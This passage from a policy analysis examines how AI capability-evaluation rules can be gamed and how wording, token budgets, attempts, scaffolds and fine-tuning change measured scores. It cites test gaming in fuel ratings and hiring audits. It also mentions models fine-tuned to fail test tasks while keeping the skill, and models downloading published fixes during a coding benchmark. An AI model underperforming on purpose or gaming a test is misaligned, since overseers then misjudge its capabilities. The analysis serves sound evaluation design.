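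Reynaert and Sallee measured the effect with records from a Dutch fuel-card company. Its customers enter their odometer reading whenever they buy fuel, which makes it possible to calculate how much they use on the road. After the authors removed unreliable entries, they had 24 million transactions from 266,000 drivers. They then calculated the difference between road and laboratory:

performance gap = (on-road consumption − official rating) / official rating

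A car officially rated at 4 liters per 100 km that uses 6 on the road has a gap of 50%. The average gap was around 12% for the oldest cars in the study and almost 55% for 2014 cars. Official consumption fell from 6.2 liters for 2006 cars to less than 4 for 2014 cars. On-road consumption fell much less, from 6.5 liters to 5.9 after 2008. An estimated 65% of the improvement in official ratings since the policy began was false. The gap grew at all ten manufacturers compared in the study.

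The study also tested more innocent explanations, such as drivers switching to different models, facing heavier traffic or changing how far they drove. After controls for these factors, the gap still grew by about 41 percentage points, or about 34 after also controlling for the car's age. More efficient cars might also encourage careless driving, but then diesels, which are about 30% more efficient, should show a wider and faster-growing gap than gasoline cars, and they don't. Most of the drivers had company cars and may not drive like other people, which affects the size of the gap more than its growth.

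This case is useful mainly because the test stayed the same while the incentive changed. The test had supplied consumer ratings for roughly a decade with a fairly small and stable gap, which widened once fines and taxes depended on the result. The study has no comparison group, because every manufacturer faced similar pressure at about the same time, and it can't show how much each trick contributed. But cost-cutting explains the timing much better than honest measurement error does. In the study's simulations, regulation also roughly triples a single firm's gain from gaming when its competitors comply honestly, so competition makes the problem worse.

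In 2017, the EU began to replace the old cycle with a longer, more varied one that takes optional equipment into account. It also introduced tests on public roads, which use portable equipment to measure pollutants such as nitrogen oxides but set no limit on fuel consumption. These tests make Volkswagen's trick harder because a manufacturer cannot know every speed and acceleration in advance. In the US, the 1998 settlement had already required truck-engine makers to test vehicles in use, according to PEER, an environmental advocacy group.

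These cases suggest that detail alone does not solve the problem. EPA specified its test far more closely than Appendix 3 of the EU Code specifies an AI evaluation, and companies used their knowledge of the test to program around it. *The Law of the Test*, Coglianese and Nash's longer study of diesel regulation, argues that flexible standards practically invite firms to find new ways to pass the test while defeating its purpose. But the European fuel ratings also suffered because the rules left open details such as tire pressure and side mirrors. Reynaert and Sallee note that the equivalent US rules are much more explicit about the test vehicle. A drafter who names an AI test therefore also has to cover how the developer prepares the model for it, and should expect developers to tune their models to anything they know in advance.

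A fixed test can mislead even if nobody tries to beat it. The Regulatory Review describes early US airbag standards, which used crash dummies the size of an average adult man. Airbags that met these standards protected many people but also killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators later added dummies of other sizes. An AI evaluation that covers only one kind of attacker has a similar weakness.

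### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, specifies the metric that auditors must report. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, and must publish a summary. The audit reports an *impact ratio* for each sex and racial group. This is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no pass mark.

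The law leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and the city's rules define that phrase narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score 49% of the weight and an interview 51%, and doesn't let the score overrule the interview, could therefore conclude that it needs no audit, though it would need one if the weights were reversed.

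*Null Compliance* (2024) examined the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching for audits and for the notices that employers must give applicants about these tools. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices.

The study's title refers to the difficulty of interpreting these numbers. An employer without a public audit may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. It may also have kept a completed audit private, or sent the notice directly to applicants. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, so the researchers do not claim a rate of non-compliance.

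Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may have been right. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that level. Several audit providers also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covers and then declined to publish the audit.

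In the earlier cost model's terms, those clients had already paid for the test (C) and were avoiding the loss from an unwelcome result (L). The city's fines could total at most $547,500 a year, whereas a published ratio below 0.8 could help a plaintiff or a federal regulator bring a much more expensive discrimination case. The law did change some behavior. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs to comply.

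Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. Not all such software makes the kind of decision that the law covers, so the difference is suggestive at most. The law fixed the formula but allowed weak data, and the audits often lacked demographic data for some applicants. The paper shows that many tools could fall below 0.8 depending on how those applicants fared.

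The city's enforcement relied on complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found this enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews. According to AI Audits USA, a commercial website, the city agency flagged one problem among 32 companies it examined, while the Comptroller's team identified at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance in the same group. These are only potential breaches, but they suggest that the agency's low count was largely a result of how it conducted its reviews.

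AI evaluation rules involve similar decisions about which models to cover. The EU Code, for example, exempts "similarly safe or safer" models from outside evaluation. Besides specifying a good test, a drafter has to specify who checks that a developer who skips it qualifies for the exemption.

### What frontier AI developers report

In its November 2025 comparison of eight companies, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of any elicitation method for five: Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Their models included Llama 4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1.

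The other three companies reported much more. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic used versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that rarely refused requests in its weapons-related tests, and improved its prompts by studying failures. OpenAI allowed GPT-5 up to 12 attempts at capture-the-flag challenges. It also reported using further training, custom scaffolds and prompting, but did not specify which evaluations used each of them, so readers cannot tell whether a particular score was obtained with these stronger methods.

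The comparison does not establish that anyone breached the Code. The institute applied Appendix 3.2 to all eight companies without noting which had signed, and both Llama 4 and R1 were released before the Code's final text. The comparison also records only whether a company mentions a method, so a company that uses a method badly still gets credit for it.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated what 12 companies promise in their published safety frameworks. They used 65 criteria and gave 0% for anything a framework didn't mention. One criterion was whether a company justifies its elicitation methods as comprehensive enough to match realistic attackers. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and five companies scored 0%. Seven of the 12 scored 10% or less for describing how later improvements, such as fine-tuning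 and scaffolding, affect their capability assessments.

These gaps matter more now that California's SB 53 holds large developers to the commitments in their frameworks. A high rating is weaker evidence than a low one, because the researchers checked only whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good or whether the company kept it. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public document about a model and its tests), although xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

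A loose reading of Article 55 of the EU's AI Act could let a developer rely mostly on a public benchmark. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how much such benchmarks would reveal. The researchers collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and used a language model to match each question to the capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code of Practice. The model's classifications agreed well with human experts' on a sample of 597 questions. They then grouped the results under the Code's four main risks.

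| Risk | Questions related to the risk | Share of all questions | Questions on the central capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| Cyber offense | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge of these threats |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research |

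The 88% figure for manipulation is misleading because it includes more than 160,000 questions that the researchers classified as tests of false statements or social bias. Many of these are ordinary exam questions that a model might get wrong. The benchmarks barely cover the other three risks, so a developer could run all six benchmarks and learn almost nothing about whether its model can help someone attack a computer network.

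However, the study doesn't show that developers rely on these benchmarks to assess such risks. The researchers mostly chose general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and left out tests built to measure dangerous capabilities. One of the omitted tests, SecureBio, is on their own list of benchmarks that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The results are best read as a warning about what the words "standardised protocols and tools" in Article 55 might allow.

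### Other explanations for missing elicitation

A developer may have reasons other than cost for leaving elicitation out of its report. One is security, since a detailed account of how evaluators got useful weapons advice from a model could help someone else get it too. This is a good reason to withhold prompts and task details, but not to withhold the number of attempts or that the model had tools, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed for some of their own tests. Companies may also want to protect their scaffolds as trade secrets, but they can say they used one without describing how it works.

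The science of evaluation is also immature. If that fully explained the shortfall, companies would tend to be weak in the same places. The ratings by Stelling and colleagues allow a rough check. An imaginary company that adopted the best commitment from any of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, three times the actual median of 18%, so much of the shortfall concerns commitments that at least one competitor has already made. Elicitation is an example, since OpenAI scored 90% on it.

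Immaturity is a better explanation where every company does badly. The imaginary company would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, and none of the 12 frameworks sets a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Developers can reasonably disagree about how much elicitation is enough, but a company can report what it did without settling that question. A shortage of money or staff might explain a small developer's silence, but it is unlikely to explain the silence of Meta or Alibaba.

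The hardest explanation to rule out is that a company tested its model thoroughly and didn't publish the details. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't distinguish weak practices from undisclosed ones without independent audits. The New York audits show that companies sometimes pay for a test and keep the result private. They also suggest that unpublished tests shouldn't be very reassuring, because employers with good ratios had less to fear from publication than those with bad ones. Similarly, an AI developer whose model fails a demanding test has a commercial reason to publicize how demanding it was, unless security concerns prevent this.

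Stelling and colleagues report that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, that the final version dropped them, and that Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations exceed the draft thresholds. A company might drop thresholds to avoid an unwelcome verdict or because it had decided they were badly chosen, and these facts fit both explanations.

The fuel-rating study could distinguish gaming from most other explanations because it had an independent measure of real consumption and covered cars from before and after the incentive changed. A similar AI study would compare developers' official scores with those of an independent team that made a full effort to elicit the same models' capabilities, and would track the gap over several years. If the gap grew mainly on tests where a high score triggers costly safeguards, and not on tests whose results developers advertise,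 immature science would be an unlikely cause.

The timing of the existing evidence also limits what it can show about the EU Code. The Future of Life Institute made its comparison nine months before the European Commission could enforce the rules, when companies risked little by staying silent and a low score on a dangerous-capability test brought them little benefit. Enforcement should make silence riskier, but it could also make low scores more valuable to developers. European fuel ratings became much less accurate once a similar incentive applied to them.

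## Which test choices change the result, and by how much

No requirement can fix every setting in an evaluation, so a drafter has to know which ones change the score enough to matter. Scores also vary by chance when every setting stays the same. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks, in which ten runs of one unchanged set-up differed by up to 6 percentage points. If a developer reports a 3-point gain from a new protocol, the gain may therefore be due to chance alone.

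In 2023, researchers estimated that prompting, tools and similar enhancements could improve a model by the same amount as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute. UK AISI repeated this range in its elicitation protocol. Newer results don't support a single multiplier. For example, a larger token budget adds almost nothing on one medical benchmark but lets recent models complete much longer hacking tasks.

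### Prompts and answer formats

A prompt can raise a score by suggesting how to divide up a task, or just by stating the answer format that the scoring software expects. Few recent experiments separate the effect of a prompt's wording from that of the rest of the test setup. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed stronger models 5% of the questions from four benchmarks about other people's beliefs and goals, then had them write harnesses for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini. The best harness raised the weaker model's average accuracy from 49% to 91%.

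Most of the gain came from ordinary code that did parts of the reasoning, from sorting questions by type, and from strict answer formats. Getting the model to reason for longer contributed little. On one benchmark, the builders found rules that a program could use to work out the answer, so part of the gain came from the program. An attacker could also use such code, but only on tasks with a similarly regular structure.

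The same prompt can also work on one model and fail on another. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that told models to help users check their answers. Raters scored 180 transcripts from three models without knowing which prompt each model had received. The prompt raised one model's score to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another's. The study tested behaviour rather than skill, but it gives reason to doubt that a rule could prescribe one prompt for every model.

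### Reasoning effort and memory

Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they think before they answer or act. Detailed recent data on this setting come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules players have to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 results for one model at six effort levels in two harnesses.

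The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context management. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
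|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The headline comparison was 62.7% against 99.9%, but those scores come from different effort levels. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is about 36 points. Changing the effort level shifts the score by 45 points in the Standard harness and by about 3 in the other. In the Standard harness, the model loses its reasoning after every move and has to work the game out again, which may be why higher effort helps so much more there. Maximum effort was the cheapest setting in both harnesses, so a developer trying to save money would have had no reason to choose a lower one.

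OpenAI had described the memory problem two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a harness that suits its models, but ARC Prize later measured a larger difference with Astra. Anyone with an ordinary OpenAI API account, including an attacker, can turn on the same settings.

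TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes the many reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The article also reports that OpenAI changed Sol's published ExploitBench score from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher figure reflects a reasoning level that customers can't buy. If a rule had set a 10% threshold on ExploitBench, the verdict would have depended on which figure the developer used.

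### Token budget

A token budget limits how much text a model can process and produce before the run ends. Small budgets cut off the longest tasks first. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour.

In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests that AISI and the company Irregular ran on their private hacking tasks. Both gave models far larger budgets than usual, with 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and newer models gained more than older ones. The samples were too small to estimate success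 rates precisely.

In July, AISI expressed the effect of the token budget as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on these hacking tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had previously estimated, using the smaller budget, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. A sevenfold increase is about 2.8 doublings, so at that rate the larger budget made as much difference as about 13 months of progress. The trend in the horizon over the past year is also about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

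Results vary much more outside hacking. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in one simple scaffold on five other benchmarks. The table gives average gains in percentage points, and its last two columns cover repeated answers and attempts.

| Benchmark | Usual budget and tested budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Resubmitting answers | Ten shorter attempts instead of one long one |
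|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million; 10 million | +11.7 | +6.4 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000; 5 million | +11.9 | +17.3 | +18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million; 10 million | +1.3 | +10.4 | +6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million; 30 million | +0.3 | +14.4 | +2.8 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000; 10 million | +0.3 | +14.2 | +28.3 |

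The two large budget gains have margins of 10 to 11 points either way, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. The usual budgets for software were already generous, so the small gains there don't mean that the budget is unimportant. AISI found a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Every model had stopped improving on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens, but all ten models that took AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million. A single minimum budget for all subjects would therefore be wasteful for some and far too low for others.

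### Number of attempts

Extra attempts help when a model succeeds only some of the time. If its chance of success on a task is p, and it makes k independent attempts, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model had a 5% chance on every task, it would solve about 40% of them at least once in ten attempts, while a model that always solves the same 5% of tasks and always fails the rest would stay at 5%. Most models fall somewhere between these extremes, and you can't tell where from one average score.

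McFadyen and colleagues tested two kinds of repetition. In the first, the model could submit another answer during the same run, and any correct answer counted. Telling the model whether each answer was right made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Such feedback is realistic for hacking tasks, because a hacker can see whether an attack worked, but less realistic for open-ended expert questions.

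The second kind divided the same total number of tokens among ten separate attempts, so it cost no more. Newer models gained less from this. On FrontierMath, three of them (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A rule that required ten attempts without setting a minimum number of tokens for each could make the test weaker.

### Tools and scaffolds

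Published results seem to conflict on how much the scaffold changes a score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. But *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, found that neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex outperformed METR's default scaffolds, one of which is a very simple loop.

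One difficulty is that researchers often run each combination of model and scaffold only once. Liu and Han repeated their runs of seven models in three production harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of 447 tasks, which four of the models attempted, eight of the 12 differences between pairs of harnesses were within 5 points.

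The exceptions depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses. OpenCode did not continue this model's responses when they reached the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found larger differences on general-assistant tasks that involve web searches and files. Five models answered up to 139 questions in three scaffolds, with three attempts per question. One scaffold was a simple loop, and the other two had the model write a plan first. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points but GPT-5.5's by only 6. Starace had predicted that the strongest models would depend least on the scaffold, but the results contradicted this. However, the simple loop had a different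 web tool from the other two, which may explain some of the gap. Reasoning mode was also off throughout, and the written plans may have partly made up for that.

Many of the largest gaps seem to arise when a scaffold lacks something the task needs. The Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, for example, did not preserve the model's reasoning. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Once a scaffold has working tools and memory, switching to another good one usually matters much less, at least in coding. A drafter would gain more by ruling out bare or broken scaffolds than by naming the best one.

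The gap may also have narrowed as models improved. Starace cites 2025 work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. On the same benchmark, the newer models that Liu and Han tested did nearly as well with only a command line as with a full product.

Giving models more tools doesn't always make a test more accurate. Liu and Han let models use the web in their early runs, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their trials. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the network.

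### Refusals and fine-tuning

A refusal usually counts as a failure in automated scoring, even if the model has the skill. Suppose a model would solve 25% of the tasks if it tried them all, but refuses a quarter of them regardless of difficulty. It would score just under 19%, below the 20% threshold in the earlier example.

Those numbers are invented, and the size of the real effect is poorly measured. Benchmarks in ordinary coding, mathematics or office work give models little reason to refuse, so their results can't show how large the effect is. A software defect in Starace's experiment does show how much interrupted attempts can distort a comparison. It ended some of Opus 4.7's attempts early, mostly in the two planning scaffolds. The gap between scaffolds on the harder questions was 14 points when those attempts were counted as failures and 28 points when they were excluded. Refusals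 could hide a difference in the same way.

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and give it practice with the tools and answer formats in a test. The comparisons of budgets and scaffolds described so far used models as their developers released them, so they don't measure how much further training would add. Indirect evidence suggests that the benefit may depend on the harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on runs from one harness lost as much as 29 points in a different harness, while the original models varied far less. An evaluator could therefore fine-tune a model, test it in an unfamiliar harness and wrongly conclude that training had not helped.

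### Model version and provider

One model name can cover several versions. Anthropic gave UK AISI two checkpoints (versions saved at different points in development) of its Mythos Preview model. McFadyen and colleagues note that the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. A developer that tested only the older checkpoint and released the newer one would have missed this capability.

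*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that, in the same coding scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0% and Claude Opus 4 scored 73.2%. That 24-point difference between model generations is larger than most differences between good scaffolds.

The provider that runs the model can also affect the result, since it chooses the hardware and default settings. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites research on mathematical reasoning in which model rankings changed with hardware, sampling settings, random seeds and prompt format. That research doesn't isolate the provider's effect, which would require running the same model through several providers with everything else held constant.

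*Frontier Lag* mainly examines how dated the models in academic papers are. Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to extract details from 18,574 papers that evaluate AI in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Where they could, they compared the model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing. They measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

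The size of that gap is uncertain because most papers don't give their test dates, so the researchers had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points, though these papers may be more careful in general.

In the audit, only 18.4% of the papers available in full text stated when the tests took place, and 21.2% of those on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on. Papers identify the model more often than the test conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a review of 159 medical papers in leading journals, which found that 96.9% gave the model version, 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 6.3% said whether the model had web access. The audit suggests that publication alone is poor evidence that a protocol meets the EU Code's "state of the art" standard.

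### Ranking the settings

Small compromises in test settings can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine settings that each preserve 95% of a model's performance. If the settings acted independently, the test would show only 63% of what the model can do, or 39% if each preserved 90%. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that real settings interact, as effort and memory did for Astra.

The ranking below weighs the size of each effect against the cost of fixing the setting. It is a rough judgement, because the effects come from different benchmarks and don't share a scale.

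| Rank | Setting | Measured effect | Cost to fix | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory between steps and a working connection to the test | 25 to 54 points | Low, and sometimes a saving | Mostly long interactive tasks and OpenAI models |
| 2 | Token budget | Hacking horizon up from 2 to 14 hours; 0 to 12 points beyond usual budgets elsewhere | Moderate | Larger for newer models; near zero on HealthBench |
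| 3 | Model version | 24 points between generations | Low, unless a late change means repeating the test | Little data on checkpoints of one model |
| 4 | Reasoning effort | 45 points in one harness, 3 in another | Low | Detailed results for one model on one benchmark |
| 5 | Number of attempts | 3 to 28 points for ten attempts | None if the total budget stays the same | Smaller for newer models |
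| 6 | Choice between working scaffolds | Mostly within 5 points in coding, up to 28 on assistant tasks | Moderate engineering time | Best choice changes with the model |
| 7 | Prompt wording | Unclear; 42 points as part of a whole new harness | Low | Few tests of wording alone |
| Unranked | Refusals and safeguards | No direct measurement | Needs a version that rarely refuses | Depends on the subject and the model |
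| Unranked | Fine-tuning | No direct measurement | High | May not carry over to another harness |

Even the token budget costs little compared with a launch delay. AISI paid about $10 per run on average at its 50-million-token limit, so running each of its 71 capture-the-flag tasks five times would cost roughly $3,550.

This order suits hacking and other long tasks. For medical questions like those in HealthBench, the number of attempts would rank near the top and the token budget near the bottom. Refusals and fine-tuning could rank anywhere, and they matter most for models that anyone can download.

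## Naming test mechanisms and setting minimums

A drafter can easily fix most of the settings in that ranking by naming them in the requirement and stating the lowest acceptable value for each. The effect depends heavily on the few words around the list.

### Four strengths of wording

In the earlier example, a bare prompt scored 5%, a basic agent 18% and a full effort 40%, against a threshold of 20%. Suppose the drafter wants the developer to use tools, a scaffold, repeated attempts and fine-tuning. The sentence could take any of these forms:

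- Examples: "The developer shall use suitable elicitation techniques, such as tools, a scaffold, repeated attempts and fine-tuning."
- A menu: "The developer shall use at least one of the following: tools, a scaffold, repeated attempts, fine-tuning."
- A mandatory list: "The developer shall use tools, a scaffold, repeated attempts and fine-tuning."
- A mandatory list with minimums: the same sentence, followed by "with at least ten attempts per task, 50 million tokens per attempt, and fine-tuning on at least 1,000 solved practice tasks."

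The costs and scores below are again invented.

| Wording | Cheapest compliant test | Cost | Reported success | Crosses 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Bare prompt, one attempt | $2,000 | 5% | No |
| Menu | Bare prompt, two attempts | $4,000 | 7% | No |
| Mandatory list | Basic agent, two attempts, an hour of fine-tuning on a dozen examples | $65,000 | 19% | No |
| Mandatory list with minimums | Basic agent at the stated values | $200,000 | 32% | Yes |

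Letting the developer choose from a menu of methods is barely better than giving a list of examples, because the developer picks the cheapest one. Requiring two methods helps only if every pair on the menu is strong enough. Menus make sense when the methods are substitutes. For instance, a developer can stop a model from refusing by fine-tuning it or by using a helpful-only version, and the drafter has little reason to care which.

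The mandatory list requires the developer to fine-tune, but an hour of training on a dozen examples would meet that requirement. The list does make some breaches easier to prove, since an auditor only has to check whether a training run took place. Under the "such as" wording, the auditor would have to argue that the test was unsuitable without a training run.

With minimums added, the cheapest compliant test still scores 8 points less than full effort, but it now crosses the 20% threshold, as does every other protocol the text permits. In the cost model, the developer therefore faces the same loss (L) whichever protocol it picks and can save only on the test itself (C), so its cost-cutting does no harm.

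This works only if the minimums are high enough. With minimums of two attempts and 1 million tokens, the developer might report 19% again. A drafter can check for this by running the cheapest compliant protocol on an existing model, then repeating it with each minimum doubled in turn. If doubling a minimum moves the score across the threshold, that minimum is too low.

High minimums for tokens and attempts needn't cost much. At AISI's price per run, ten attempts at 50 million tokens each would cost about $100 per task. Most of the expense is staff time for fine-tuning and scaffold work, and good minimums for that work are also harder to write.

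A qualifier such as "where appropriate" after "fine-tuning" turns a mandatory item back into an example, because the developer decides what is appropriate. If the drafter needs an exception, it should depend on a fact that an outsider can check, such as how much computing power was used to train the model.

### Choosing mechanisms from the threat

Requiring every mechanism for every model would be wasteful, and trials with human users are expensive. The required mechanisms should depend on whom the rule is meant to guard against and what those people could do to the model. UK AISI notes that malicious actors differ in their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, their computing resources, and the subject expertise needed to write good prompts and judge the answers.

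In the table below, each row adds to the ones above it.

| Class of misuser | What they could do to the model | What the test must include |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with an ordinary account | Rephrase and retry, use the product's tools, copy a published jailbreak (a prompt that gets past refusals) | The product's tools and memory, repeated attempts, a version that rarely refuses, and a trial with human users if the harm takes hands-on work |
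| Programmer with paid access | Build a scaffold, pay for long runs, fine-tune if the developer sells that service | A purpose-built scaffold, a large token budget, and fine-tuning if customers can buy it |
| Anyone, if the public can download the model | Retrain it freely and strip out its refusals | Fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself |
| Well-funded group that has stolen the model | Hire experts and run large training jobs | Fine-tuning on expert data, with the highest minimums |

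The requirement itself should name these classes. Under the EU Code, the developer writes the risk scenarios, so a developer whose scenarios include only novices avoids most of what the table requires. A requirement leaves less room for this when it ties a mechanism to a fact about access, as in "If the public can download the model, evaluators shall fine-tune it on the tasks under test." Anyone can check whether a model is available for download or whether a company sells fine-tuning.

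The first row lists the version that rarely refuses because an inability claim is about what the model is able to do. A developer that wants to rely on refusals has to test its safeguards against people trying to break them.

There are good reasons to require at least basic fine-tuning, even if a company that keeps its model on its own servers objects that outsiders cannot fine-tune it. After release, users will try far more prompts and tools than any evaluation team can, and a moderately fine-tuned model gives some idea of what they might find. Fine-tuning also makes it harder for a company to pass by adjusting its model to fail the test tasks while keeping the underlying skill.

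The objection is stronger against the last row. Months of training on expert data could reveal a capability that no customer can reach, and the developer would then have to add safeguards against people who could use that capability only by stealing the model. Whether that is reasonable depends on the company's security, which needs a separate check.

Whether to require a trial with human users depends on who does the work. An agent that breaks into a network does everything itself, so testing it alone comes close to measuring the danger. Someone who wants to make a pathogen has to handle the equipment, and the model's score on written questions doesn't show whether they would succeed. Testing the model alone can underestimate the danger, because a person can catch the model's mistakes and the two may do better together than either would alone. It can also overestimate the danger, because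 a novice can misread good instructions.

In 2025, OpenAI used a demanding mechanism from the third row before it released open-weight models, which anyone can download. It assumed that attackers would fine-tune them, so it fine-tuned the larger model itself to do as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks, including by removing its refusals. The fine-tuned model generally did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk threshold in both areas, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

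The case shows that a large developer can fit this kind of test into a commercial release, but not that others would do so without a rule. OpenAI also decided for itself how much training was enough. Its conclusion relied on the earlier verdict about o3, so if OpenAI under-elicited o3, the error carried over. A requirement that named fine-tuning and set a minimum would have given outsiders a standard for judging OpenAI's effort.

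### What existing guidance offers a drafter

Guidance on elicitation contains many named techniques and few numbers, and all of it is voluntary.

By 2024, evaluators of autonomous agents had written a fairly demanding procedure that required the best available scaffold. It also required at least basic fine-tuning, so that the model would follow instructions and use its tools properly. At a minimum, the scaffold had to let the model reason step by step, use a command line and see the output, and manage tasks too long for its memory. Evaluators with several versions of a model or scaffold had to use the one that performed best, or justify trying only some of them.

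The most useful part of the procedure was how it classified failures. A *spurious* failure, such as a refusal, a crashed tool, or a model giving up with most of its budget unused, has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. A *real* failure, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. The procedure also covered trade-offs, where a fix for one task causes problems on others. For example, checking every step may help a model make fewer mistakes on a short task but cause it to run out of tokens on a long one.

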